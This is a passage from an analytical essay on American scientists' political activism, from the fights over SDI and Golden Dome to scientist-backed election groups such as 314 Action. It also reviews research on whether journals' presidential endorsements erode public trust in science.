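Donald Trump revived Reagan's larger ambition in January 2025, when he ordered a national missile defence that he later named the Golden Dome. He put its price at $175 billion and expected it to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029 (PBS, 2026).

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors made up about 70% of the acquisition cost. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* explains why they are so expensive. An interceptor has only three to five minutes to reach a rising missile, so it must orbit very low, where atmospheric drag limits its life to about five years. The office assumed 7,800 satellites, with nearly 1,600 replacements a year. It concluded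 that Russia or China could still overwhelm the system, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, rejects the estimate and says he will stay within $185 billion. He may be planning a smaller system than the one the budget office costed, since the office had to choose an illustrative design. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that his staff first briefed the office only five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026. At that hearing Angus King, an independent, concluded from the cost estimates that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards".

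Physicists remain sceptical too. An American Physical Society panel reported in 2025 that even a small attack with relatively unsophisticated missiles would be very hard to stop reliably, and would probably remain so for about fifteen years.

Golden Dome depends more heavily on one party than SDI did. Its money has come through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the majority pass spending without the other party's votes. Reconciliation provided $24.4 billion in 2025, and the administration wanted to get almost all of the $17.5 billion it requested in 2026 the same way. SDI's budget won many Democratic votes in the House in 1985.

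That dependence now worries Republicans. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reported in August 2026 that Guetlein thought the effort would probably end if it did not get the extra money. In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee sharply cut the request in a draft bill and said that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The committee objected at least partly to how the administration pays for Golden Dome, so its cut is weak evidence that Republicans have accepted the physicists' doubts.

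### Survival, access, trust and policy

The leading organisations in the fight over SDI, the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Federation of American Scientists and the American Physical Society, came through it well and still exist. The campaign also attracted people whom earlier protests had put off. Bridger mentions James Melcher, an MIT engineering professor and self-described conservative who had felt alienated from the student radicals of the 1960s and whose rebellion began with Reagan's Star Wars speech.

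Several people on the critical side of the Star Wars debate gained high office, mostly under Democrats. Clinton made Gibbons his science adviser and Perry his defence secretary, and Obama later made Carter defence secretary. None of them had led the public campaign, and Perry and Carter were defence experts whom a Democratic president might have chosen anyway. Richard Garwin, who had led it, sat on Rumsfeld's commission and signed its report, though he still opposed the system that Republicans used the report to justify. So a prominent critic could still do official work on missile threats while Republicans controlled Congress.

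The campaign probably did little lasting harm to public trust in scientists. The wide gap that Pew now finds between the parties opened after the COVID-19 pandemic began, more than thirty years after the physicists' pledge.

The policy was the least durable of the four, and partisanship explains only some of that. The increases after 1994 followed directly from that year's election. Clinton saw no need for them at the time, and North Korea had not yet fired its rocket over Japan. The much larger increase of 2002 also came just after a change of president. Without those Republican victories, the treaty might well have lasted longer.

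Changes in the threat better explain why Democrats accepted the result. In 1984 Carter thought a new nuclear power was unlikely to use long-range missiles against the United States, and he gave little importance to defences against such countries. North Korea's later tests made that judgement look poor. His doubts about stopping a massive attack have held up much better, and the interceptors in Alaska were never meant to stop one. Technology mattered less, because those interceptors are ground-based rockets that strike warheads in mid-flight, the less exotic kind of defence that Carter thought might suffice for a modest goal.

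## Which of the scientists' election groups have lasted?

Some scientists have tried to change who holds office, whereas the physicists who opposed SDI mostly tried to persuade politicians already there. The oldest surviving election group founded by scientists, the Council for a Livable World, has raised money for congressional candidates since 1962. A newer one, 314 Action, backs only Democrats and spent more than $22 million on the 2026 elections. Groups formed to support one presidential candidate have lasted much less time. The 1964 committee for Johnson did not continue after he won, and the scientists who campaigned for John Kerry in 2004 had to start a new organisation to carry on.

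### Leo Szilard's plan for the Senate

In late 1961 Szilard concluded that clever ideas for arms control were useless without political power. He decided to focus on the Senate because it must approve treaties. Every state has two senators, and an election costs far less in a thinly populated western state than in a populous one. Senators also serve six-year terms, so donors would not have to pay again as soon as they would for House members. Lanouette and Grufman (2012), in *Leo Szilard and the Founding of Council for a Livable World*, call this a rational cost-benefit calculation.

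Szilard toured universities with a speech called "Are We on the Road to War?" and asked listeners to pledge 2% of their income to candidates who shared his aims. He thought he needed 25,000 people, but by late February 1962 he had about 400.

The council's supporters gave more than $58,000 to help elect six senators in 1962 and $124,000 to help elect nine in 1964, or roughly $10,000 and $14,000 per winner. According to Physics Today, the council generally picked candidates who had a fairly good chance of winning. It preferred close races between two people who disagreed sharply, where a little extra money might decide the result.

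The first candidate the council endorsed, George McGovern of South Dakota, won his Senate seat in 1962 by 597 votes. With a margin that small, the council's help may well have decided the race, but the same is true of the help he got from others. The council's effect on policy was less clear. The Senate approved the test ban treaty the next year by 80 to 19, so it would have passed without the six senators the council had just helped to elect.

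In 1966 the council expected to raise over $100,000, mostly for the Democrats Lee Metcalf of Montana and Roy Romer of Colorado and the Republican Mark Hatfield of Oregon. Hatfield opposed the Vietnam War and his Democratic opponent supported it, so a scientist who cared mainly about war had good reason to prefer the Republican. Hatfield and Metcalf won, and Romer lost.

### Why the council now looks Democratic

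The council still says it has endorsed Republicans, Democrats and independents. But the three endorsed candidates named in *It’s our birthday! 30 facts you might not know about the Council* (2020) are all Democrats: McGovern, Joe Biden and John Tierney, a former congressman who was then the council's executive director. By that year it had endorsed 41 sitting senators and 74 sitting House members. It gave no breakdown by party, but most of them were almost certainly Democrats. In its profile on Idealist, a site for non-profit organisations, the council says the members of Congress it has helped support "progressive" positions on national security. In June 2026, under a Republican president, it was arguing against further war funding.

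The change probably happened mainly because Republican senators turned away from arms control agreements. Thirteen voted in 2010 for New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, but none supported the Iran nuclear agreement five years later. The council worked for both agreements, so there are now fewer Republicans it can support.

The council's own agenda may have narrowed the choice further. Its questionnaire for candidates covers defence spending and wars in the Middle East as well as nuclear weapons. A Republican who favoured a treaty with Russia could easily disagree with the council about the Pentagon's budget.

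The Council for a Livable World has survived its lean towards Democrats and was still publishing its newsletter in August 2026. Its members' donations still go directly to candidates' campaigns and totalled nearly $1.2 million in 2018. Nuclear arms treaties have lasted less well, and New START, the last one restricting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

### The 2004 campaign for John Kerry

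On 21 June 2004, 48 Nobel laureates published a letter that attacked George W. Bush's science policies and endorsed Kerry, his Democratic opponent. Five scientists had gathered the signatures in ten days. They included Burton Richter, a physicist who had run the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center; Harold Varmus, a former director of the National Institutes of Health; and Henry Kelly, the president of the Federation of American Scientists, which had been cautious in 1964.

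Republicans answered quickly. Nick Smith, who chaired the House subcommittee on research, called the signers "passionate liberal ideologues" with a long record of supporting Democrats, according to Physics Today's *Push for Kerry by Scientists Draws Republican Ire* (2004). Vice President Dick Cheney's office pointed out that 16 of the 48 had given money to Democratic candidates. Richter replied that 32 had not, which "didn't make it sound to me like it was a very partisan group".

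This was a good joke but a weak argument. Most Americans never give money to a candidate, so the 32 could have voted for Democrats all their lives without appearing in donation records. A group in which one person in three has given to Democrats is unusually Democratic, and all 48 had just endorsed a Democrat. Richter had better evidence that Smith's word "ideologues" fitted him badly. He had published an article supporting Bush's withdrawal from the Kyoto agreement on global warming, and his last dinner at the White House had been at Reagan's invitation.

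Varmus said that he and many others supported Kerry partly because of the Iraq war and the government's handling of social and economic issues. Some of his colleagues wanted to talk only about science, since a Nobel Prize in medicine gave Varmus no special knowledge of Iraq. The scientists who judged Goldwater's character in 1964 had faced the same difficulty.

The organisers' more specific complaints about science were that the administration no longer sought scientific advice without regard to politics and had let politics intrude on stem-cell research. John Marburger, Bush's science adviser, replied to such critics that federal spending on research and development had risen by 44% since 2001. Richter and others answered that most of the increase was for defence. Both claims could be true, but they did not settle whether officials had distorted scientific findings.

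That autumn some scientists took the argument to voters. The Nation's *Scientists and Engineers for Change* describes a new group of that name that planned to send ten Nobel laureates around the battleground states. One founder, Vint Cerf, was a registered Republican and a computer scientist who helped design the internet. The speakers took much of their material from reports by the Union of Concerned Scientists, according to Popular Science's *Political Science*. Richter insisted that the laureates who signed the letter and the Union were not working together, but voters who heard a laureate cite the Union's report at a rally against Bush were unlikely to see them as separate.

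Scientists had run a larger campaign in 1964 and had backed the winner, though Kelly said he knew of no precedent for scientists supporting a candidate in this way. Bush was re-elected, and Richter later thought the scientists had organised too late to have much influence.

### Scientists and Engineers for America

Some of the same people founded Scientists and Engineers for America in September 2006, and this time they meant the group to last. Within a few weeks it claimed nearly 5,000 members, but a hostile writer noted in First Things' *There They Go Again* that people could join by signing up for email alerts. Its advisers included eight Nobel laureates and both of Bill Clinton's science advisers, including John Gibbons, the former head of the Office of Technology Assessment. It started with a budget of $250,000, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Form Group To Enter Political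 Debate*.

The group began as an organisation under section 527 of the tax code, which let it campaign on issues but not endorse candidates. In practice it criticised Republicans. Its director, Mike Brown, singled out a letter in which George Allen, a Republican senator in a tight race in Virginia, said there was little evidence that people were causing global warming. Physics Today's *Scientists go political in new organization* (2006) reported that Kelly wanted the group to be nonpartisan and to criticise either party. Neal Lane, the other Clinton adviser, conceded that most of the people involved were "probably Democrats" and expected opponents to call the group liberal.

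Brown also found it hard to work with other scientists' organisations after the 2006 elections, because most were nonpartisan. By April 2007 the founders had set up a nonpartisan charity to do most of the work and left the original 527 nearly dormant. Physics Today's *Campaign aims at scientists and engineers* (2007) described the new plan to train scientists to run for office, starting with school boards. An official of the American Physical Society emailed 1,500 of its members to see whether anyone was interested. Of the 396 who replied, 98 said they would consider running if they had support, about a quarter of those who answered and under 7% of those he emailed.

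The change improved the group's relations with others. Vernon Ehlers, a Republican congressman and physicist who had disliked its role in the 2006 campaign, offered to help it write a guide to running for office. In 2008 the group organised a coalition of 19 science organisations, including the National Academy of Sciences, to ask every candidate for Congress seven questions.

But the money did not last. In its last tax return on record, for 2009, the charity reported revenue of $163,140 and assets of $39,845. It was still offering guidance to candidates in 2011. The IRS revoked its tax exemption on 15 May 2013, according to 501c3Lookup's *Scientists and Engineers for America Inc*, a page based on federal records. The date fits the automatic revocation for failing to file for three years, so the group probably gradually stopped operating without formally closing.

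Two explanations fit the timing. Bush left office in January 2009, which removed the grievance that had brought most of the members together. The group had also dropped partisanship and stopped attacking politicians two years earlier, which may have made it less exciting to donors. Both causes were present by 2009, and the accounts don't show how much each contributed.

In 2011, Ehlers and Bill Foster, a Democratic physicist who had just lost his seat in Congress, formed a committee called Ben Franklin's List to raise money for scientists and engineers of either party, with no ideological test. That May, Foster announced that he was running for Congress again and would have to withdraw, because he could not lead a nonpartisan organisation while standing as a Democrat. Dean (2011), in *Groups Call for Scientists to Engage the Body Politic*, reported that Foster feared his departure would be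 "a mortal blow". Ehlers had retired from Congress and could not run the project alone. Others later relaunched it as Franklin's List, with Shane Trimmer as executive director, but it never became as prominent as the openly Democratic group that followed.

### 314 Action

Shaughnessy Naughton founded 314 Action in 2016 and named it after the first three digits of pi. It recruits, trains and funds Democratic candidates with backgrounds in science, medicine and engineering. Naughton told Undark (2018) that scientists were "generally less ideological" than other politicians and more interested in solving problems. All of the roughly 20 candidates her group endorsed for Congress that year were Democrats, though if scientists are less ideological, one would expect some Republicans among them to be worth supporting.

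314 Action did reasonably well in its first big test. It spent about $2.5 million through its political action committee, and Scientific American's *Scientist–Politicians Rack Up Wins on Election Day* reported that eight of its candidates for Congress won, more than Naughton had expected. Marshall (2018), in *Most science candidates lost, but is that a win for Trump?*, counted about four dozen scientists who had run for federal office, most of whom lost. 314 Action had backed fewer than half of them, and its candidates did better than the rest, perhaps because it chose stronger ones.

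314 Action grew under presidents of both parties. It counted 248 Democrats whom it had helped to elect or re-elect in 2024, when Trump won back the White House (314 Action, 2025). Seven were new members of Congress, but 225 held state or local office. The count leaves out candidates who lost, so it is weak evidence of how much difference the group made.

The 2026 campaign was much bigger. Eos' *Hundreds of candidates put the science in political science* reported that the group had received nearly three times its usual number of applications. By October the group had spent $14.5 million in Democratic primaries and $7.6 million on the general election. It had also forwarded $6.6 million in donations directly to candidates. Szilard's council has always done essentially the same thing on a smaller scale. The group's average donation is $17, according to its website.

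*MEMO* (Giagnorio, 2026), a press release from the group, lists the six close House races that received the general election money. Almost half went to the California race between the paediatrician Richard Pan and Kevin Kiley. The group applies its party test more strictly than its scientific one. Pan was one of two physicians among the six candidates, but the group introduced a third candidate as an "engineer-by-training" and a fourth, Manny Rutinel of Colorado, as a former state representative and first responder.

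Democrats won the House in November and took most of the close races, according to the headline of News From The States' *Democrats win sizable US House majority amid sweep of close races* (2026). Annie Andrews, a paediatrician whom 314 Action had been working with since at least 2025, won a Senate seat in South Carolina after talking about the state's measles outbreak in her campaign. These results were good for the group, but they do not show that its $22 million was decisive, because a Democrat in a close district had a strong chance that night whoever paid for the advertisements.

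### Does partisanship help a group survive?

| Group | Active | Whom it supported | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council for a Livable World | 1962 to present | Supporters of arms control, now mostly Democrats | $1.2 million for candidates in 2018 |
| Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey | 1964 | Lyndon Johnson | About $500,000 |
| Scientists and Engineers for Change | 2004 | John Kerry | Not known |
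| Scientists and Engineers for America | 2006 to about 2011 | No candidates, but at first critical mainly of Republicans | $163,140 in 2009 |
| Ben Franklin's List | 2011, later relaunched | Scientists and engineers of either party | Not known |
| 314 Action | 2016 to present | Democrats with scientific or medical backgrounds | More than $22 million in 2026 |

The two groups that supported a presidential candidate both ended with his campaign, although Johnson won and Kerry lost. Neither winning nor money was evidently enough to keep a group going. The 1964 group raised about twice as much as Scientists and Engineers for America had at its launch, even before adjusting for inflation. The Kerry campaigners carried on for a few years by finding a new purpose.

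A permanent purpose was not enough to make a group last either. Scientists and Engineers for America could have gone on training candidates indefinitely, but it ran short of money. Ben Franklin's List, which would always have had scientists to support, depended on two politicians, one of whom wanted to go back to Congress.

The council is the main counterexample to the idea that partisanship keeps a group alive. It has lasted more than six times as long as 314 Action, and it began by choosing candidates for their views on arms control, whatever their party. Both surviving groups ask donors to help particular candidates win, and new elections come every two years. Donors can easily see what their money is for. Scientists and Engineers for America asked people to pay for training and questionnaires, which are useful but harder to get excited about. This explanation is plausible, but two survivors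 are too few to test it.

314 Action has also not yet faced the conditions in which the earlier groups failed. Donald Trump has been president or a leading contender for most of the time it has existed, so its donors have almost always had a reason to give. Its record year in 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, suggests that it can survive without a Republican president to oppose, but Trump was on the ballot that year. An election in which the Republican candidate alarms scientists no more than most politicians do will be a harder test.

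314 Action's partisanship makes it harder to work with Republicans, even while donations come in. Most of the physicians who have served in Congress were Republicans, although Democrats made significant gains in 2026 (Simmons-Duffin, 2026, *It was a big night for doctors to win seats in Congress*). A Republican doctor in the House might agree with 314 Action about measles vaccines, but he has little reason to work with a group that will spend money to defeat him. Ehlers was willing to help Scientists and Engineers for America once it stopped campaigning against his party. 314 Action cannot make the same change without giving up the purpose its donors fund.

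## Does taking sides cost scientists public trust?

The scientists' election groups that lasted needed money only from people who agreed with them, but public trust also depends on people who disagree. Experiments show that a candidate's supporters lose a great deal of trust in a scientific journal, and perhaps a little in scientists generally, when they learn that the journal has endorsed the candidate's opponent. But conservatives' confidence in science was falling long before most of the recent endorsements, and nobody has shown how long the loss of trust from an endorsement lasts.

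### *Nature* endorses Joe Biden

The journal *Nature* endorsed Biden against Donald Trump in October 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how learning of the endorsement affected Americans' views of the journal. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 adults online and asked whom they would vote for if they could choose again. He then showed a random half a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot and a link. The summary highlighted *Nature*'s criticism of Trump's handling of the pandemic and its expectation that Biden would do better. The other half read about the journal's new visual design.

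Zhang analysed the 3,885 people who preferred Biden or Trump. The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A fall of 0.85 would move someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the bottom fifth.

| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
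| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| Requests for *Nature*'s article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

The declines among Trump supporters were all statistically significant, but only the first gain among Biden supporters was. Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement already trusted *Nature* somewhat less than Biden supporters did. Reading about it doubled the gap between the two groups' views of whether the journal was unbiased, and made the gap between their views of its knowledge three and a half times as wide.

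The third row shows what people chose to read. Zhang offered them easy-to-read articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, and they could choose *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic, news websites or any combination of these as sources. Among Trump supporters, 37% of the control group asked for *Nature*'s article, but only about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement did. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so they had good reason to want the information. They may have got it from the Mayo Clinic instead, in which case they missed little by not reading *Nature*'s article.

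Before showing either message, Zhang asked people how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed anyone. Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. This suggests that they were learning something new about the journal, not just annoyed by a reminder of the election. A journal's first endorsement may do more damage than later ones because many readers will already trust the journal less after the first.

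*Nature* gained very little from its endorsement, which hardly changed anyone's opinion of how the two candidates would handle the pandemic or use scientific knowledge. Zhang's estimates are consistent with a shift of at most 0.12 standard deviations in Biden's favour. He surveyed people nine months after the election, when few were probably still undecided, so an endorsement might persuade slightly more voters during a campaign. Endorsements can also bring in money and volunteers, as 314 Action's partisanship has done, but Zhang did not measure those gains.

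Zhang acknowledges that he showed the endorsement could damage *Nature*'s reputation, not that it did. He had participants read about the endorsement, but many Trump supporters outside the study may never have heard of it. He questioned participants only once, right after they read the message, so he could not tell how long the effect lasted. And because the message combined an endorsement of Biden with criticism of Trump, he could not tell whether the criticism alone would have done the same damage.

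### Other experiments on endorsements

Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed Zhang's data. They confirmed the strong effect on trust in *Nature* among Trump supporters, but found weaker evidence that the endorsement reduced trust in scientists generally. They did not survey anyone new, so they tested Zhang's analysis but not whether another sample would respond the same way.

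*Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (2026), by Syropoulos and colleagues, reports three preregistered experiments with 6,281 people. According to Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, some participants read a neutral description of a journal, while others read the same description with excerpts from the journal's writing about the candidates. The experiments covered five journals from the 2020 election and three from 2024.

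People who read the political excerpts trusted science less. They were more likely to think it lacked impartiality and that scientists' personal values shaped their findings. Both moderates and conservatives lost trust, while liberals' trust barely changed. The result for moderates matters because Zhang had left out the 9% of his sample who wanted neither Biden nor Trump. Their loss of trust suggests that an endorsement can put off people who are not committed to the other side.

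The effects on trust in science as a whole were probably modest. In 2020 The Conversation published the first results of two surveys with the same design, of 2,975 and 1,000 people, which may be among the three experiments. The researchers called the effects small but statistically significant, and did not know whether the effects would last. They also found that people who trusted science less were less likely to say they would wear a mask or follow other health advice. People don't always do what they say they will in a survey, so this is weaker evidence about behaviour than Zhang's count of the articles people asked for.

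Some of the journals in these experiments had criticised Trump without endorsing Biden. A journal may therefore lose trust without endorsing anyone, although the combined results don't show whether endorsements did more harm than criticism alone.

### Speaking up for a policy

Scientists seem to risk much less when they recommend policies. One of the researchers behind a 2014 study described it in The Conversation. That summer, a George Mason University team led by John Kotcher asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The team wrote six versions of the post, which Eos describes as different levels of advocacy. According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, five of the six did not harm Wilson's credibility or that of his colleagues.

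Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. He lost none when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, an equally specific policy. So people's opinion of the policy, or of a climate scientist recommending it, probably mattered as much as how strongly he argued.

*Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reported that Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the study but warned scientists not to mistake it for "a green light". Donner had earlier suggested that scientists' public statements lie on a scale, and that the more scientists rely on their own values, the greater the professional risk they take. Zhang thinks this explains why his results differ from Kotcher's. A scientist who recommends a policy is lower on Donner's scale than one who tells people how to vote to get it.

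A simpler reason may be that a Republican can agree with Wilson about power plants and stay loyal to his party, but he can't follow *Nature*'s advice without voting against his party's candidate. Zhang points to research showing that people often grow more hostile to someone when they learn that person is connected with the other party. If so, the connection itself causes much of the loss of trust.

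The two experiments cannot show whether recommending a candidate reduces trust more than recommending a policy, because they differed in other ways too. Kotcher's team used a fictional, unknown scientist and ran its experiment before Trump entered politics, while Zhang used a famous journal and a president whom many of his participants had voted for. A proper comparison would show people the same scientist or journal recommending a policy in one version and a candidate in another.

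Some kinds of activism can also damage scientists' credibility when they endorse no one. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* includes an experiment with about 640 people in which activism made scientists seem less credible and reduced trust in their field. The effect was smaller among people who already trusted science, and the loss of trust in the field was not statistically significant among those with very high trust in science. Scientists who judge the effect of their activism by their friends' reactions are therefore likely to underestimate the harm.

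Scientists can also lose credibility by expressing political views on social media. Pielke cites research on academics' use of Twitter in which people found politically neutral scientists the most credible, and scientists lost credibility as they expressed stronger views on either the left or the right. This evidence is useful because journals' presidential endorsements have favoured Democrats, so experiments on them cannot show whether liberals would lose trust in a journal that backed a Republican.

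### The March for Science

Scientists and their supporters held marches across the United States and abroad on 22 April 2017, three months after Trump took office. According to Pielke, more than a million people attended and over 100 scientific organisations endorsed the event. The organisers called it political but not partisan. Of 110 scientists surveyed at three of the marches, about 72% identified as Democrats and one identified as a Republican. The sample is small, but a larger one seems unlikely to have included many Republicans.

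Motta (2018), in *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, surveyed members of an online panel three days before the march and again two days after it. Liberals' opinions of scientists improved and conservatives' worsened, but opinions of scientific research hardly changed. Similarly, Zhang found that the Trump supporters in his study became no less likely to believe that people are changing the climate. Both results suggest that people can think less of scientists without immediately rejecting their findings.

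Motta studied a real event, an advantage over the experiments. His participants heard about the march, if at all, the way they normally heard news. But he had no comparison group that the march could not have reached, so other news might have contributed to the results, although five days left little time for that. He also stopped collecting data after two days.

The public was more optimistic about the march. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Divided on Whether Recent Science Protests Will Benefit Scientists' Causes*, 44% of adults thought the protests would increase public support for science, 44% thought they would make no difference, and 7% thought they would do harm. The optimists may have been right, because liberals did warm to scientists. Marchers who wanted to rally people already on their side had some success, whereas *Nature* gained almost no trust from Biden's supporters in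 Zhang's experiment.

### Fifty years of surveys

Any lasting harm from taking sides might show up in long-running polls such as the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since the 1970s whether they have a great deal of confidence, only some or hardly any in the people running the scientific community. Gauchat (2012), in *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere*, analysed 30,802 answers from 1974 to 2010. Conservatives began the period with more confidence than liberals or moderates and ended it with the least. The share of conservatives with a great deal of confidence fell from 48% to 35%, according to WGBH (2012), while the other groups changed little.

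When the survey began, ten years after thousands of scientists had called the conservative candidate, Goldwater, unfit to be president, conservatives trusted the scientific community at least as much as liberals did. This is evidence against the idea that the campaign against Goldwater turned conservatives against science. They may have trusted scientists even more in 1963, before the survey existed, but any lasting loss of trust was evidently too small to put them behind liberals.

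The fight over the Star Wars missile defense program also had little visible effect on trust in scientists. In the 1980s, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to express a great deal of confidence in them, and *The Strange New Politics of Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, estimates that Republicans fell behind around 2008. Conservatives did start to trail liberals in the early 1980s, but Gauchat found that a gradual decline fit the survey answers better than sudden drops after the elections of Reagan and George W. Bush. A single dispute would not be expected to produce a gradual decline.

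Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies public disputes about science, thinks people have read far too much into Gauchat's figures. In a piece for the Cultural Cognition Project, he pointed out that Gauchat counted only the most enthusiastic of the three answers. Fewer than 10% of either liberals or conservatives ever chose "hardly any". If "only some" confidence means distrust, then most liberals have distrusted scientists for forty years too. Conservatives also consistently ranked the scientific community second among the survey's 13 institutions, ahead of organised religion and major companies.

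Gauchat replied that he largely agreed, but that the change over time still needed explaining. He added that a small, well-organised minority can block a policy even if most people admire science. Kahan's figures rule out a widespread rejection of science before 2010, while Gauchat's show that conservatives' enthusiasm for it was declining.

The gap has since become much larger. In the 2021 General Social Survey, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community. Pew, which asks about scientists rather than the scientific community, found in 2024 that 88% of Democrats and a smaller majority of Republicans, 66%, had at least a fair amount of confidence in them. The gap looks smaller in Pew's figures partly because they include people with only a fair amount of confidence, which is Kahan's point.

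### Other reasons for the gap

Part of the gap arose because people changed parties rather than changed their minds about science. An analysis of more than fifty years of data, summarised by the Harvard Kennedy School, found that people without college degrees, religious people and rural residents had always trusted scientists less. Many people in such groups moved to the Republican Party, which lowered the party's average trust in scientists. This is partisan sorting, as in Fiorina's imaginary electorate.

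People do not change parties quickly enough to explain how trust changed during the pandemic. According to Pielke, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in scientists fell from 39% in 2020 to 23% in 2023. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* describes a "sudden and massive divergence" between liberals and conservatives and considers the role of the presidency, but says it is not obvious which recent changes in either group caused it. The journals made their endorsements in the same months that officials were closing schools and arguing about masks. No poll can separate those influences, but the lockdowns may have mattered more, since they affected nearly everyone and few people read *Nature*.

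The longer decline may have more to do with scientists' work for the government. Oreskes and Conway (2022), in *From Anti-Government to Anti-Science*, trace conservatives' hostility to science to their dislike of government regulation. Gauchat had earlier suggested something similar. From the 1970s, scientists increasingly advised agencies that regulated business, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, so conservatives could come to resent science without hearing of any scientist endorsing a candidate.

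Research from 2025 and 2026 also suggests that the distrust goes beyond a reaction to endorsements. CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests* describes a University of Amsterdam survey of 7,800 American adults about 35 scientific fields. Conservatives were more sceptical than earlier research had suggested, even of fields that contribute to economic growth. The University of Florida's *Support for scientific funding doesn’t have to be partisan* (2026) attributes distrust of federal science agencies less to ideology than to a belief that scientific elites are out of touch. An endorsement from an eminent journal might well reinforce that belief, but an unpopular mask rule could too.

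Rising confidence among Democrats also contributed to the gap. *Political polarization of trust in science* argues that neither liberals' growing trust nor conservatives' shrinking trust matches how trustworthy science is. A movement that gains trust only among Democrats may therefore be benefiting from party loyalty, and could lose that trust if the party changed its position.

Scientists have moved towards the Democrats too. Republicans have received only about 5% of professors' political donations since 2016, and about 2% at Ivy League universities. The Republican share has also fallen at Christian colleges. Among scientists and engineers at ten large energy companies, it fell from about half in 2008–2012 to about a tenth in 2018–2020. Those companies' executives remained far more willing to give to Republicans.

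Few voters look up donation records, so scientists' donations have probably done little to reduce public trust in them. The donations are more useful as evidence of what first turned scientists away from the Republican Party. If campus politics had been the cause, scientists at oil companies should have moved much less than academic scientists. Hostility to scientific findings among Republican leaders could have driven away both groups and also led Republican voters to distrust scientists. But educated people have moved left in many Western countries, so part of the shift may be unrelated to disputes over science.

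### The argument over *Scientific American*

In 2020 *Scientific American* endorsed Biden, the first presidential candidate it had backed in its 175 years. It endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024. A critic at UnHerd asked what tax deductions, which the second endorsement discussed, had to do with science. Democrats and Republicans disagree about taxes because they want different things, and knowing physics or biology does not settle who is right. The same objection applied to the laureates who backed John Kerry partly because of Iraq. It applies less to a complaint that a president has ignored evidence about a virus.

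The historian Rick Perlstein thought the 2024 endorsement "doesn't go nearly far enough". He sees scientists' neutrality as a norm, and argues that Americans have often had to break norms to defend democracy. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, threatened to enlarge the Supreme Court when it was striking down New Deal laws. Perlstein also says that restraint doesn't appease conservatives. He found more than a hundred Facebook pages calling for Barack Obama's impeachment in December 2008, before Obama took office.

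Perlstein's best example is C. Everett Koop, Reagan's surgeon general. Koop devoutly opposed abortion, and Reagan had appointed him to please Christian conservatives. During the AIDS epidemic he sent every household a report that recommended condoms, and he later found no evidence that abortion caused psychological harm. Perlstein writes that conservatives then permanently ostracized him. Koop was clearly not a Democratic campaigner, so his case shows that a scientist can lose a party's goodwill just by reporting findings it dislikes.

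Scientists may still have trust to lose. Perlstein says that conservatives' contempt for liberals does not depend on the evidence, but the Trump supporters in Zhang's study changed their opinion of *Nature* sharply when they learned something new about it, and those who were surprised changed most. Perlstein's claim that science and right-wing thought are incompatible is also hard to reconcile with Gauchat's data, in which conservatives began with the highest trust of any group. Roosevelt's threat worked because he had the power to carry it out, whereas a journal that breaks a norm can only offer voters its opinion.

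Defenders of endorsements can still argue that silence can do harm. In an editorial responding to Zhang's study, *Nature* argued that, given Trump's record, staying silent in 2020 had not been an option. It endorsed Harris in 2024. If a president means to cut research or disregard medical evidence, a journal that says nothing may keep its readers' trust while the research is destroyed anyway. This is a serious argument for speaking out but a weaker one for an endorsement, because the journal could criticise the policy without telling people how to vote, and Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

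In *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, Hyde accepts that politicised science can still be objective, but thinks it loses so much trust that scientists should stay out of politics except in rare cases. People will disagree about which cases qualify. The organisers of the 1964 campaign, for example, also thought they were facing a unique danger.

Pielke objects to institutions taking sides, because they claim to serve everybody. He doesn't object to individual scientists doing so, and says he does it all the time. His evidence includes a 2006 conversation with Frank Press, who had been president of the National Academy of Sciences during the dispute over the Star Wars missile defence programme. Press told him that the Academy never studied the programme because so many of its members had signed a petition against it that politicians would have dismissed the result. Pielke puts the share at roughly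 60%, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' list contained nearly half of the members. Either share would have made it easy for the Pentagon to dismiss a study. Yet the American Physical Society did its own study while thousands of physicists were boycotting the programme. The Academy could have tried to do the same, so it was partly its own choice not to.

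## Why did climate science divide the parties when other causes did not?

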